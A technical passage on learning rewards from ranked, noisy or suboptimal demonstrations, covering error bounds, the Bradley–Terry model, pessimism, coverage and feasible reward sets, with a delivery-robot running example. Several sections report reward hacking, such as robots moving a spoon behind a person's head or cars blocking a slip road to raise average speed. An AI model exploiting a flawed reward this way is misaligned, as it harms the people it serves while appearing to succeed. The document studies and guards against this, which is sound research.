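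Even the angle between the learned and true weights is not enough to tell whether the learned policy will beat a demonstration. The weights (0.6, 0.5), which treat collisions as good, are more than 70 degrees away from the robot's true weights, and the bound on their loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, too large to guarantee an improvement. But they fit the ranking of A, B and C, and they lead to the reckless corner, which beats C. The weights (−0.01, −1) are only 57 degrees away from the true weights, but they make the robot park. A ranking restricts the direction of the error as well as its size, so it can guarantee an improvement even when the error bound is too large to do so.

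### Errors where the new policy goes

All the conditions so far are sufficient but not necessary, and none of them is something the learner can check. The learner knows neither the optimal return nor the optimal policy's features nor the error in its own reward. It can avoid the first two by comparing its policy with the demonstrations instead of the optimum:

J(π̂ | R\*) − J(D | R\*) = [ J(π̂ | R̂) − J(D | R̂) ] + e(π̂) − e(D)

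The bracketed term is the improvement that the learned reward predicts, which the learner can calculate or estimate. An improvement is certain if this prediction exceeds 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). With ŵ = (0.6, −0.1), the robot predicts an improvement over C of 4.8 − 2.0 = 2.8. The reckless corner differs from C by (5, 2), so a total weight error of 0.3 can inflate this prediction by at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The true improvement is therefore at least 1.3, and its actual value is 2.2. The learner still needs an outside guarantee that its total weight error is at most 0.3.

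The equation also shows that only reward errors in the states visited by the demonstrations or the new policy affect the comparison. Data from the demonstrations can keep the errors in their own states small. Errors in the new policy's states are harder to control, because the learner chooses the policy after learning the reward, and optimisation tends to steer the policy towards states that the reward overvalues. The learned reward that rewards the robot for blocking doorways has this kind of error.

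Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this failure with rewards learned from comparisons. In simulated robot tasks with known true rewards, they added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce trajectories of different quality, and trained neural network rewards on 52,326 error-free comparisons per task. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward.

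| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a small signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute distance. The two are the same in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this policy 277 and the policy trained on the true reward 124, but their true returns were −27 and 129. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, but the learned reward was wrong. Tien and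 colleagues also found cases where a reward with higher accuracy on held-out comparisons produced a worse policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the optimised policy with a base policy, which is closer to the question of beating a demonstrator. In all five settings studied, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a chatbot, the training reward was correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy encountered, but optimising it without restraint gave a policy worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the training reward was the average speed of all cars, which normally goes with short journeys. The optimised cars stopped on the slip road and blocked everyone behind them, so the traffic already on the motorway sped up. The true return fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. Most of the five training rewards were written by hand,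 but the chatbot's was learned from human preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a guarantee that needs the reward to be accurate only on average, and only where the base policy goes. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If the mean squared error there is at most 1 per cent of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.99. Let μ(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's:

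χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base, summed over all states and actions

Their theorem implies that the new policy beats the base policy if

predicted improvement per step > σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the base policy. Suppose the new policy spends 21 per cent of its time on something the base policy does 1 per cent of the time. This alone contributes 0.2²/0.01 = 4 to χ². With r = 0.9, the predicted improvement must then be at least 0.87 standard deviations, while with r = 0.99 it must be at least 0.28. If the base policy is the demonstrator, this guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator's expected return but not over the best recording.

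Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the improvement under the worst true reward that has the given correlation. Their bound guarantees a larger improvement than the earlier one, but algebra shows that it is positive under exactly the same condition, so it does not enlarge the set of policies guaranteed to beat the base policy.

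Both guarantees apply only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues explain that the correlation puts no limit on the reward in places the base policy does not visit, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. This severely restricts a learner meant to improve on its demonstrations, because it can only change how often it does things the base policy already does. A linear reward relaxes the restriction because errors in a few weights determine the errors everywhere, and Liu and colleagues give a version of their method for that case.

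Recent work on language models and other generative models also combines the reward error on the training data with a factor for how far the policy moves away from that data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the distance between the new policy's outputs and the reward model's training data as this factor. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a path of policies between the one the learner would choose and the one it would choose if it knew the true reward. Its bound on regret becomes large if the data are sparse anywhere along this path. The paper therefore recommends collecting judgments on outputs that cover the path, not only on outputs from the starting model.

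### Noisy rewards without linearity

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, set out to remove the assumption that the reward is linear. They model a demonstrator who is good at planning but misjudges rewards. Whenever the demonstrator considers an action, the reward appears to be

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + βε

where r is the true reward, ε is random noise and β sets its strength. The noise is drawn afresh for every action and every decision, and it does not depend on the state. It follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the maximum of many random quantities.

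Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Huo and colleagues argue that the demonstrator approximately sees Q\* plus noise of strength β/(1 − γ), and picks the action that looks best. If the noise is Gumbel, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(λQ\*(s, a)), where λ = (1 − γ)/β. This has the same form as the choice model of Jeon and colleagues, with λ as the measure of reliability.

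Their theorem describes a learned policy in the same way, with a λ of its own. The policy is certain to beat the average demonstration if

V\*(s) − V^D(s) > (2√2 R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √( E[ Φ(s) − λΨ(s) ] )

The left-hand side is again the demonstrator's shortfall, R_max is the largest possible size of the reward, and E is the average over the states that the optimal policy visits. Φ and Ψ are positive quantities that depend on the state and on Q\*, and this Φ is unrelated to feature expectations. Φ also depends on the width of a narrow bell curve that stands in for the optimal policy's single best action. Huo and colleagues conclude that improvement is easier when the demonstrations are worse, the horizon is shorter and λ is larger. They interpret a larger λ as a more accurate learned reward.

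The constant in front matches the one in a bound on copying an expert from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020). In that bound, the quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's choices and the copy's, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The horizon factor is squared because a copying mistake lowers the reward immediately and can also lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow.

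If the square root in the new theorem also contains a KL divergence, with the optimal policy as the expert, then for a finite set of actions the divergence in each state is −log p, where p is the probability that the learner picks the best action. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the constant multiplying the root is about 28,000, while the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200. The condition can therefore hold only if −log p averages less than 0.00005, so the learner must pick the best action about 99.995 per cent of the time, even when the demonstrator is as bad as possible.

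The noise assumption is also strong because it treats errors as fresh at every decision. Such errors tend to average out, but a learned reward is usually wrong in the same way every time. The reward with ŵ = (0.6, −0.1) penalizes every collision too little, and the spoon-feeding robot's reward overvalues every position behind the head. Because these errors repeat, no value of λ describes them.

The condition that the shortfall exceeds 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) applies to any learned reward and any true reward, linear or not. The error function in the D-REX theorem can already take any form, and once the feature gap is gone, the proof does not use the weights. The condition contains only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and covers systematic as well as random errors, but it still requires a limit on the error in every state the new policy might reach.

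## What changes when rankings are noisy or incomplete?

So far the judge has made no mistakes, so the true weights have satisfied every inequality in the ranking. But robots B and C differ by only 0.2 in true return, and a real judge who watched both recordings could easily put them in the wrong order. Suppose the judge ranks B above both A and C. The inequalities become w₁ − w₂ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0, which exclude the true weights. Half of the remaining directions make the robot park, so one wrong answer is enough to remove the guarantee. A learner designed to handle mistakes needs a model of how often they happen.

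### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If trajectories i and j have returns J(i) and J(j), the judge prefers j with probability

P(j above i) = exp(J(j)) / (exp(J(i)) + exp(J(j))) = σ(J(j) − J(i))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the choice model of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β = 1. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and the judge becomes more reliable as the difference grows. The robot's judge would put B above A 73 per cent of the time and C above B only 55 per cent of the time. For a majority vote to be right 95 per cent of the time, the judge would have to compare A and B 11 times, and B and C about 270 times.

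T-REX fits its reward network with this model. Brown and colleagues minimise the loss

L(R̂) = − Σ log [ exp(R̂(j)) / (exp(R̂(i)) + exp(R̂(j))) ], summed over pairs with j ranked above i

where R̂(i) is the total learned reward along trajectory i. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the judge's answers. A reward that contradicts an answer pays a penalty but stays in the running.

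T-REX needs this tolerance even when the ranking is perfect, because it trains on short stretches of the demonstrations to get more examples. In the locomotion tasks, it used 5,000 random pairs of 50-step stretches from 1,000-step trajectories and labelled each pair by the ranks of the whole demonstrations. A stretch of C that contains a collision therefore counts as better than a stretch of A that contains a delivery. Such errors may not occur at the rates the model assumes.

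### What noise adds

A noisy judge gives information that a perfect one cannot. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers j equals J(j) − J(i), so the frequency of the answers reveals the size of the difference in return. If the judge prefers B to A in 73.1 per cent of a large number of comparisons, the difference is ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.0. If the judge prefers C to B in 55 per cent, it is 0.2. The learner then has two equations,

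w₁ − w₂ = 1.0 and w₁ + w₂ = 0.2

whose only solution is (0.6, −0.4), the true weights. The perfect ranking of the same three robots left a wedge 90 degrees wide and did not even determine whether collisions were bad. With 100 judgments of each pair, the estimate of the collision weight would have a standard error of about 0.15, which is usually enough to settle its sign.

The equations are correct only if the judge's reliability depends solely on the difference in return. If a judge spotted collisions more easily than missed deliveries, the frequencies would differ and the equations would give the wrong weights. If the judge follows the model but β is unknown, the frequencies still determine the direction of the weights but not their length.

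### How fast the estimate improves

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this estimator for linear rewards. Let n be the number of comparisons, d the number of features, and xᵢ the feature difference in comparison i. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights ŵ satisfy

‖ŵ − w\*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

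where C is a constant. (The full statement also has a small regularisation term, for cases where the comparisons leave some direction open.) The error shrinks like √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

The norm on the left-hand side weights errors by the data. It is defined by

‖e‖_Σ² = (1/n) Σ (e · xᵢ)²

which is the mean squared error in the predicted return differences *of the pairs that the judge compared*. An error in a direction in which those pairs never differ costs nothing. If the judge compares A with B a million times, the bound becomes tiny, but the learner still knows nothing about the direction (1, 1).

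The constant γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability of preferring one trajectory over another. When one trajectory is far better, the judge almost always prefers it, so it is hard to estimate from the preference frequencies how much better it is. The value of p(1 − p) is about 0.2 for a return difference of 1 and about 0.00005 for a difference of 10. The largest possible difference grows with trajectory length, so the guarantee can weaken exponentially as trajectories get longer.

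These results assume fixed features. For a reward that is nonlinear in its parameters, such as a neural network, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that does not go to zero as n grows. They leave open whether this term can be removed.

### Why optimising the estimate can fail

A small error on the compared pairs does not ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example in which the policy chooses once among four actions and the true reward weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

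| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The judge compares a₁ with a₂ n − 1 times and a₂ with a₃ once. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about the first feature, which makes a₁ and a₂ so bad. The judge gets that comparison wrong with probability σ(−1), about 27 per cent. When this happens, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive, and the learner chooses a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1.0 compared with a₄. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is, because the extra comparisons all concern the second feature.

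In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimate converged in the data-weighted norm but the policy it produced did not improve.

### Pessimism and coverage

The remedy is to judge each policy by the worst weights that the data leave plausible. Zhu and colleagues take all the weights within the error bound of ŵ as a confidence set, which contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. They then score a policy by its lowest return over that set, measured relative to a reference point v:

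score(π) = ŵ · (Φ(π) − v) − f × ‖Φ(π) − v‖_Σ⁻¹

Here f is the radius of the confidence set, the right-hand side of the error bound. The factor it multiplies is the *coverage term*,

‖u‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u), where Σ = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

It equals the largest error that a weight error of size 1 on the compared pairs could cause in the policy's predicted advantage over v. It is small when the compared pairs often differ in the direction u and infinite when they never do.

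In the four-action problem, with a₃ as the reference, the coverage term is about 1 for a₄ and about √n for a₁ and a₂. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty on a₄ disappears as data accumulate, while the penalties on a₁ and a₂ do not. The learner therefore avoids them even after the judge's mistake. In general, the loss of the pessimistic policy compared with the optimal one is at most a constant times

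f × ‖Φ(π\*) − v‖_Σ⁻¹

so the comparisons must cover the optimal policy but need not cover every bad one. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For tasks with more than one step, their result assumes that the learner knows the dynamics.

The reference point makes the method useful for beating demonstrations. Let v be the feature totals of the best demonstration. The score is then a lower limit on the policy's margin over that demonstration, the noisy counterpart of the margin rule for error-free rankings. Copying the demonstration scores 0, so a policy with a positive score beats it with probability at least 1 − δ. That requires

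predicted improvement > f × coverage term

and the learner can calculate both sides, given a value for f. A learner that cannot tell which demonstration is best can demand a positive score against each of them, using the same confidence set.

In the robot example, suppose the judge splits n judgments evenly between the pairs (A, B) and (B, C). The feature differences are (1, −1) and (1, 1), which make Σ the identity matrix, so the coverage term is the straight-line distance on the map of parcels and collisions. The brisk corner is 4.47 from C. If ŵ is close to the true weights, the corner's predicted improvement over C is 3.2, and the learner can certify it once f falls below 3.2/4.47, or about 0.72. By the usual large-sample approximation, this takes about 60 judgments at 95 per cent confidence, or about 65 to certify an improvement over all three demonstrations. That is more than the two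 judgments needed from a perfect judge, but far fewer than the 270 needed to establish the order of B and C, which the learner does not have to know.

### Leaving the region of the demonstrations

A policy that beats every demonstration usually has to do things that no demonstration did. With a linear reward, this is compatible with the coverage requirement, because moving twice as far from the best demonstration in the same direction doubles both the coverage term and the predicted improvement. Whether the learner can certify a policy therefore depends on the direction of the move, and a direction that is safe for a small step is safe up to the edge of the reachable set. If the judge has compared only A and B, the only covered direction is (1, −1). With enough judgments, the pessimistic learner moves from B to (5.6, 0.4), the point that a cautious learner reached with one error-free comparison.

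The situation is much worse if every state has its own weight. A state that appears in no comparison then adds a direction with no coverage, and the learner cannot certify any policy whose advantage depends on that state. Most theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, deals with this kind of problem and measures coverage by the *concentrability coefficient*. This is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the target policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the recordings. If the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time in a state that makes up 1 per cent of the recordings, the coefficient is at least 20. Steier (2025) states in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite. A linear reward is one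 such assumption.

Recent work narrows down which policies the data must cover. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces pessimism with a single-state problem, where the coverage coefficient depends only on how often the data include the best action. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the loss of both greedy and pessimistic policies trained on learned rewards. The greedy bound requires the data to cover a set of actions that includes the one with the highest learned reward, while pessimism subtracts a penalty that grows with each policy's own coefficient. Neither bound is informative when the relevant coefficient is infinite.

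Comparing whole trajectories raises a further difficulty, because a trajectory can be rare even when each of its steps is common. In a ten-step task, suppose the recorded behaviour chooses the right action half the time at each step, and a wrong action does not change which state comes next. Each right action has a coverage coefficient of 2, because the optimal policy takes it twice as often as the recorded behaviour does. But only one recording in 1,024 contains all ten right actions, so the coefficient for the whole trajectory is 1,024. Earlier analyses of preferences often required coverage of whole trajectories. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) replaces this requirement with coverage of the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits, which reduces the coefficient in this example from 1,024 to 2.

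Asking more questions about the same recordings does not make up for poor coverage. *OPRIDE* (2026) compares a learner that can run new trajectories and ask about them with one that can ask only about recordings. The second learner pays an extra cost of about

√( C log(N|ΔR|) / (N(1 − γ)) )

where C is the concentrability coefficient, N is the number of recordings, |ΔR| measures how many reward differences are possible and γ is the discount factor. The number of questions does not appear. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every purely offline preference learner that depends on coverage and dimension, so a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this dependence either.

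A learner that can still choose its comparisons can improve its coverage by asking about the pair whose feature difference has the largest coverage term, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. In the four-action problem, it would stop comparing a₁ with a₂ and instead compare a₁ with a₃ or a₂ with a₄, since these pairs differ in the neglected first feature as well as the second.

Exact pessimism is impractical for large neural networks. Zhu and colleagues point out that language model developers get a similar effect by penalising a policy for moving away from the model it started from. But this penalty applies to every departure, even in directions the comparisons cover well, so it also limits how much the policy can improve on that model.

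### Ranking several items at once

A judge who orders K trajectories gives more information than one who compares two. The standard extension of Bradley–Terry to such rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge picks the best trajectory, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. The robot's judge would pick C first with probability 0.47 and then B over A with probability 0.73, so the probability of the correct order, C, B, A, is about 34 per cent.

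The learner can maximise the likelihood of a whole list of K items, or split the list into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. T-REX splits its ranking, and so did OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings. Splitting ignores the dependence between pairs from the same list, which can never put A above B, B above C and C above A. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge and that both give good policies when combined with pessimism. With enough data, the full likelihood is more accurate. In simulations with three features, its error was smaller than that of splitting for lists of four, and its relative advantage was larger for lists of nine. Their finite-sample bound is worse for the full likelihood because it grows with K², but they think this is a weakness of the proof. They also assume that K is small, citing advice that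 people should rank no more than about seven options.

### Correct comparisons that lead to the wrong reward

Splitting a complete ranking into pairs gives every possible pair. When some pairs are missing, maximum likelihood can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. Kim and colleagues prove this for a single choice among three actions, of which only a₁ has any true reward. The version below sets a free parameter in their proof to 0.01.

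| Demonstration | Behaviour | True return | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Always a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Middling (two of these) | a₁ 1% of the time, a₂ 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Worst | Always a₃ | 0 | 0 |

The judge makes three correct comparisons, ranking the best demonstration and both middling ones above the worst. The learner looks for non-negative rewards that add up to 1 and maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

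Moving reward from a₃ to a₂ makes all three answers more likely, so a₃ gets none. Let t be the reward of a₁, which leaves 1 − t for a₂. The log-likelihood is

L(t) = 2 log σ(0.99 − 0.98t) + log σ(t)

and its slope is

L′(t) = −1.96 σ(0.98t − 0.99) + σ(−t)

At t = 0 the slope is −0.53 + 0.50 = −0.03. The function is concave, so the slope stays negative as t increases, and the maximum is at t = 0. The learner therefore gives all the reward to a₂ and always takes it, for a true return of 0. No policy could have beaten the best demonstration, which was already optimal, but the learned policy does worse than even the average demonstration.

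The model's assumptions about the judge explain why. Under the true reward, a middling demonstration is only 0.01 better than the worst, so the model predicts that the judge will choose between them almost at random. Two correct answers out of two therefore suggest a larger difference. The three answers together have a probability of 0.27 under the learned reward and 0.18 under the true one. When a judge is noisy, a learner can infer the size of a difference from how reliably the judge answers, but this judge is more reliable than the model predicts.

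The number of middling demonstrations also matters. The two here contribute two terms that favour a₂, against one that favours a₁. With only one middling demonstration, a₁ would be slightly ahead. The terms conflict because the rewards must add up to a fixed total. If each reward could separately rise to 1, the learner would give 1 to both a₁ and a₂. Raising the total gives a₁ some reward, but always less than a₂.

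What the learner lacks is any comparison between the best demonstration and the middling ones. Suppose the judge now makes both of these comparisons, correctly placing the best first. It still pays to give a₃ nothing, since moving its reward to a₁ makes all five answers more likely. The slope gains the term

3.96 σ(−0.99(2t − 1))

The slope at t = 1 is now −0.98 + 0.27 + 1.07 = 0.37. This is its lowest value, so the slope is positive everywhere, the maximum moves to t = 1, and the learner recovers the true reward. Even one of the two comparisons would raise the reward of a₁ to about 0.89, enough for the learner to choose the right action.

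The repair depends on the balance of comparisons in the data. If seven middling demonstrations beat the worst one but the judge compared only two of them with the best, a₂ would win again. Comparing every middling demonstration with the best prevents this, however many there are.

The example shows a failure on an incomplete ranking, although Kim and colleagues present it as a failure of methods like T-REX. T-REX as published draws its pairs from a full ranking, which would include the missing ones. Kim and colleagues' own method succeeds on the same demonstrations, but it also receives a limit on each demonstrator's error, and in this example those limits identify the best demonstration as optimal. The failure is more likely with collections of separate comparisons, where some pairs appear many times and others never.

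Treating comparisons as inequalities avoids the problem of repetition, since a hundred copies of an inequality constrain the reward no more than one does. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, adding each comparison as a linear constraint on the reward. They assume no model of the judge and bound the errors on unseen pairs. They also report an example in which maximum likelihood fails and their method finds the optimal policy. In the three-action problem, the original three inequalities would not determine whether a₁ or a₂ is better, but either of the missing comparisons would be enough to decide. But if the inequalities are strict, even many correct comparisons cannot outweigh a wrong one.

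### When the learner cannot see everything

The analysis so far assumes that the learner knows the feature totals of every trajectory, but a robot whose bumper sensor misses some collisions does not know them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that receives only noisy observations of a hidden state. The learner uses a learned model of the environment to estimate the probability of each hidden state from the history, then computes the features from these estimates. The judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, using the features that a correct model of the environment would give.

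The error in the learned weights is then at most the sum of three parts:

- a sampling error, which shrinks like √(d/n) as before;
- an error from the inaccurate model of the environment, which distorts the features of every trajectory;
- an error from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

More comparisons reduce only the sampling error. If ε is the average error in the estimated state probabilities, the other two parts of the error together are at most of order √ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants that may be large. A learner at that level should improve its model of the environment instead of asking the judge for more comparisons. The result also requires the influence of the distant past on the hidden state to fade, so that old mistakes fade too. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that this condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

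### Features that happen to follow the ranking

A learner's features may include every relevant one and also irrelevant ones that increase with rank. Suppose the robot has a horn, and A, B and C sound it once, twice and three times. With the horn as a third feature, the ranked differences are (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The true weights, (0.6, −0.4, 0), and the weights (0, −0.4, 0.6), which reward the horn instead of deliveries, give the same return differences. Both therefore predict the same answers with the same frequencies, and no number of judgments on these recordings can distinguish them. A robot that optimises the second set can park and sound its horn all day. This is a failure of coverage, because deliveries and horn use never vary separately in the recordings. Adding one recording with many deliveries and no horn would correct it.

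Tien and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots. In their reaching task, the true reward depends only on the arm's distance from the target and the effort it uses, but the reward network also received the joints' angles and speeds. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also rewarded joint speed, so the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features. Leaving them in also drove the trained policy much further from the data used to learn the reward. Noisy preferences and missing relevant features made such errors worse.

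## Can known limits on the demonstrators' mistakes replace a ranking?

Demonstrations cannot always be ranked. Suppose one driver of the delivery robot is good with lifts, another is good with ramps, and they are equally good overall. A judge cannot rank them, but the company that trained them may know roughly how far each falls short of a perfect driver. Such a suboptimality bound rules out any reward under which a driver falls short by more than the bound.

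The *feasible reward set* contains every reward that passes this test. Kim and colleagues build one set for each demonstrator and keep only the rewards that are in every set.

### From a bound to a constraint

A policy's *occupancy measure*, d(s, a), is the share of its discounted time that it spends taking action a in state s. Its return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the sum of r(s, a)d(s, a), written r · d. If demonstrator k falls short of the optimum by at most εₖ, then

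r · d − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for the occupancy measure d of every policy

Each of these inequalities is linear in the reward. It is enough to check the corners of the set of occupancy measures, but a task with many states has far too many corners to list. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, avoid the list for a single expert by adding an unknown value v(s) for each state. The later paper extends this to several demonstrators. The constraints are

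v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state), for every state and action

(1 − γ) × (average v at the start) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator

The first line requires v to be at least the best achievable value, and the second limits how far each demonstrator can be from it. Both are linear in r and v, so standard software can search the set.

The robot has only five corners, so its bounds can be checked directly. Demonstrations A, B and C fall short of the optimum by 4.4, 3.4 and 3.2. Suppose the learner knows these limits for B and C, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to exactly 1.

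| Weights | Best policy | Shortfall of B (limit 3.4) | Shortfall of C (limit 3.2) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4), the true weights | Brisk | 3.4 | 3.2 | Yes |
| (0.3, −0.7) | Careful | 2.7 | 3.1 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | Reckless | 6.0 | 5.0 | No |
| (0.2, 0.8) | Reckless | 3.6 | 2.6 | No |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | Parked | 3.0 | 4.0 | No |
| (−0.6, 0.4), the reversed weights | Hits things, delivers nothing | 3.8 | 4.0 | No |

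The feasible weights range from about (0.27, −0.73) to (0.6, −0.4). All of them lead to the careful or the brisk corner, so the robot earns at least 3.0 and certainly beats C. The two bounds also show that collisions are bad, which the ranking of A, B and C did not establish.

Any policy's shortfalls under the true and reversed weights add up to 7.2. Demonstrators B and C are slightly better than halfway between the worst and best achievable returns, so they fall short by more under the reversed weights than under the true ones. Bounds on their shortfalls can therefore exclude the reversed weights, which no unranked recording can do alone. Demonstrator A falls short by 4.4 under the true weights and only 2.8 under the reversed ones, so a correct upper limit on its shortfall can never exclude the reversed weights.

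### Suboptimal experts alongside an optimal one

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies bounds in an easier setting, where the learner also observes an optimal expert. Its example is a racing company that employs professionals, test drivers and trainees. The optimal expert shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. If a trainee takes some of the other actions and is known to lose little by doing so, that limits how bad those actions can be.

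Let ζ(s, a) be the loss from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the optimal expert's actions. The main theorem states that a reward is feasible exactly when it makes the optimal expert optimal and, for every suboptimal expert i and every starting state s′,

Σ nᵢ(s from s′) × πᵢ(a | s) × ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ, summed over all states and actions

Here nᵢ is the expected discounted number of visits that expert i makes to state s, πᵢ is that expert's policy, and ξᵢ is the bound. The losses from individual actions add up to the expert's total shortfall, so a bound on the total also bounds each loss.

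In a small example, the two experts choose different actions in one state. The optimal expert's choice implies only that the reward for its action, r₁, is at least the reward for the other expert's action, r₂. If the other expert loses at most 0.5, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5, which rules out a quarter of the remaining reward pairs when both rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second expert adds no information if it always copies the optimal one, or if the bound on its loss is as large as the greatest possible loss.

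Castro and colleagues found a defect in learning from an expert who never chooses the disastrous action b, and adding an upper limit on the loss of a second expert who always chooses b does not repair it. The second expert loses 101, so any valid upper limit is at least 101 and also allows the superficial reward, under which that expert loses only 1. A lower limit above 1 would exclude the superficial reward. Poiani and colleagues show that their theorem also holds for lower limits, with the inequality reversed.

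Smaller sets do not come with smaller data requirements. To estimate the feasible set to within ε with probability 1 − δ, a learner that can query a simulator in any state needs, in the worst case, at least about

|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

queries, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is already the requirement with only the optimal expert. Suboptimal experts can add a second requirement, which grows as the probability of their rarest action shrinks, because the learner must estimate that probability to apply the bound. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when every bound is no larger than this smallest probability.

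If the data include an optimal expert, no policy can beat the best demonstrator, so the smaller set is useful mainly when the environment changes. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) drops the optimal expert and defines the feasible set for a single demonstrator whose shortfall lies in a known range [L, U]. It proves that learning this set accurately can require at least one observation of the demonstrator for every state, even when the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. A robot with a camera has too many possible states for that.

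Their alternative is to test one proposed reward at a time and measure how far the demonstrator's shortfall under it lies outside the range. Suppose an optimal expert chooses a muffin over a cake. Rewards of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake are outside the feasible set, and so are rewards of 0 and 1, but the test gives the first pair an error of 0.01 and the second an error of 1. With linear rewards and dynamics, the exploration needed for this test depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

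### Several demonstrators and no optimal one

Kim and colleagues intersect the sets of several suboptimal demonstrators. They require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and assume the bounds do not exclude the rewards they want to recover.

Adding another demonstrator never enlarges the intersection, and shrinks it exactly when the bound ε′ on that demonstrator's shortfall is less than its largest shortfall under any reward still in the intersection. For the robot, A's shortfall is at most 4.4 under all the weights that B and C leave, so a correct bound on A rules out none of them.

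Checking this condition requires a search over the whole set. Theorem 3.5 gives a simpler sufficient condition:

ε′ < α / |Z|

Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time that the new demonstrator spends outside Z. The proof uses a reward that equals 1/|Z| for every pair in Z and 0 elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short of the optimum by α/|Z|, so the bound on its suboptimality excludes the reward if it is below α/|Z|. If Z has 100 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 20 per cent of its time outside Z, the bound must be below 0.002. This threshold is small partly because the rewards must add up to 1 over all pairs.

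The two recovery theorems concern the *gap*, which is the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any feasible reward. Theorem 3.6 bounds it by closeness to optimal behaviour. For any mixture of demonstrators with occupancy d and average bound ε,

gap ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

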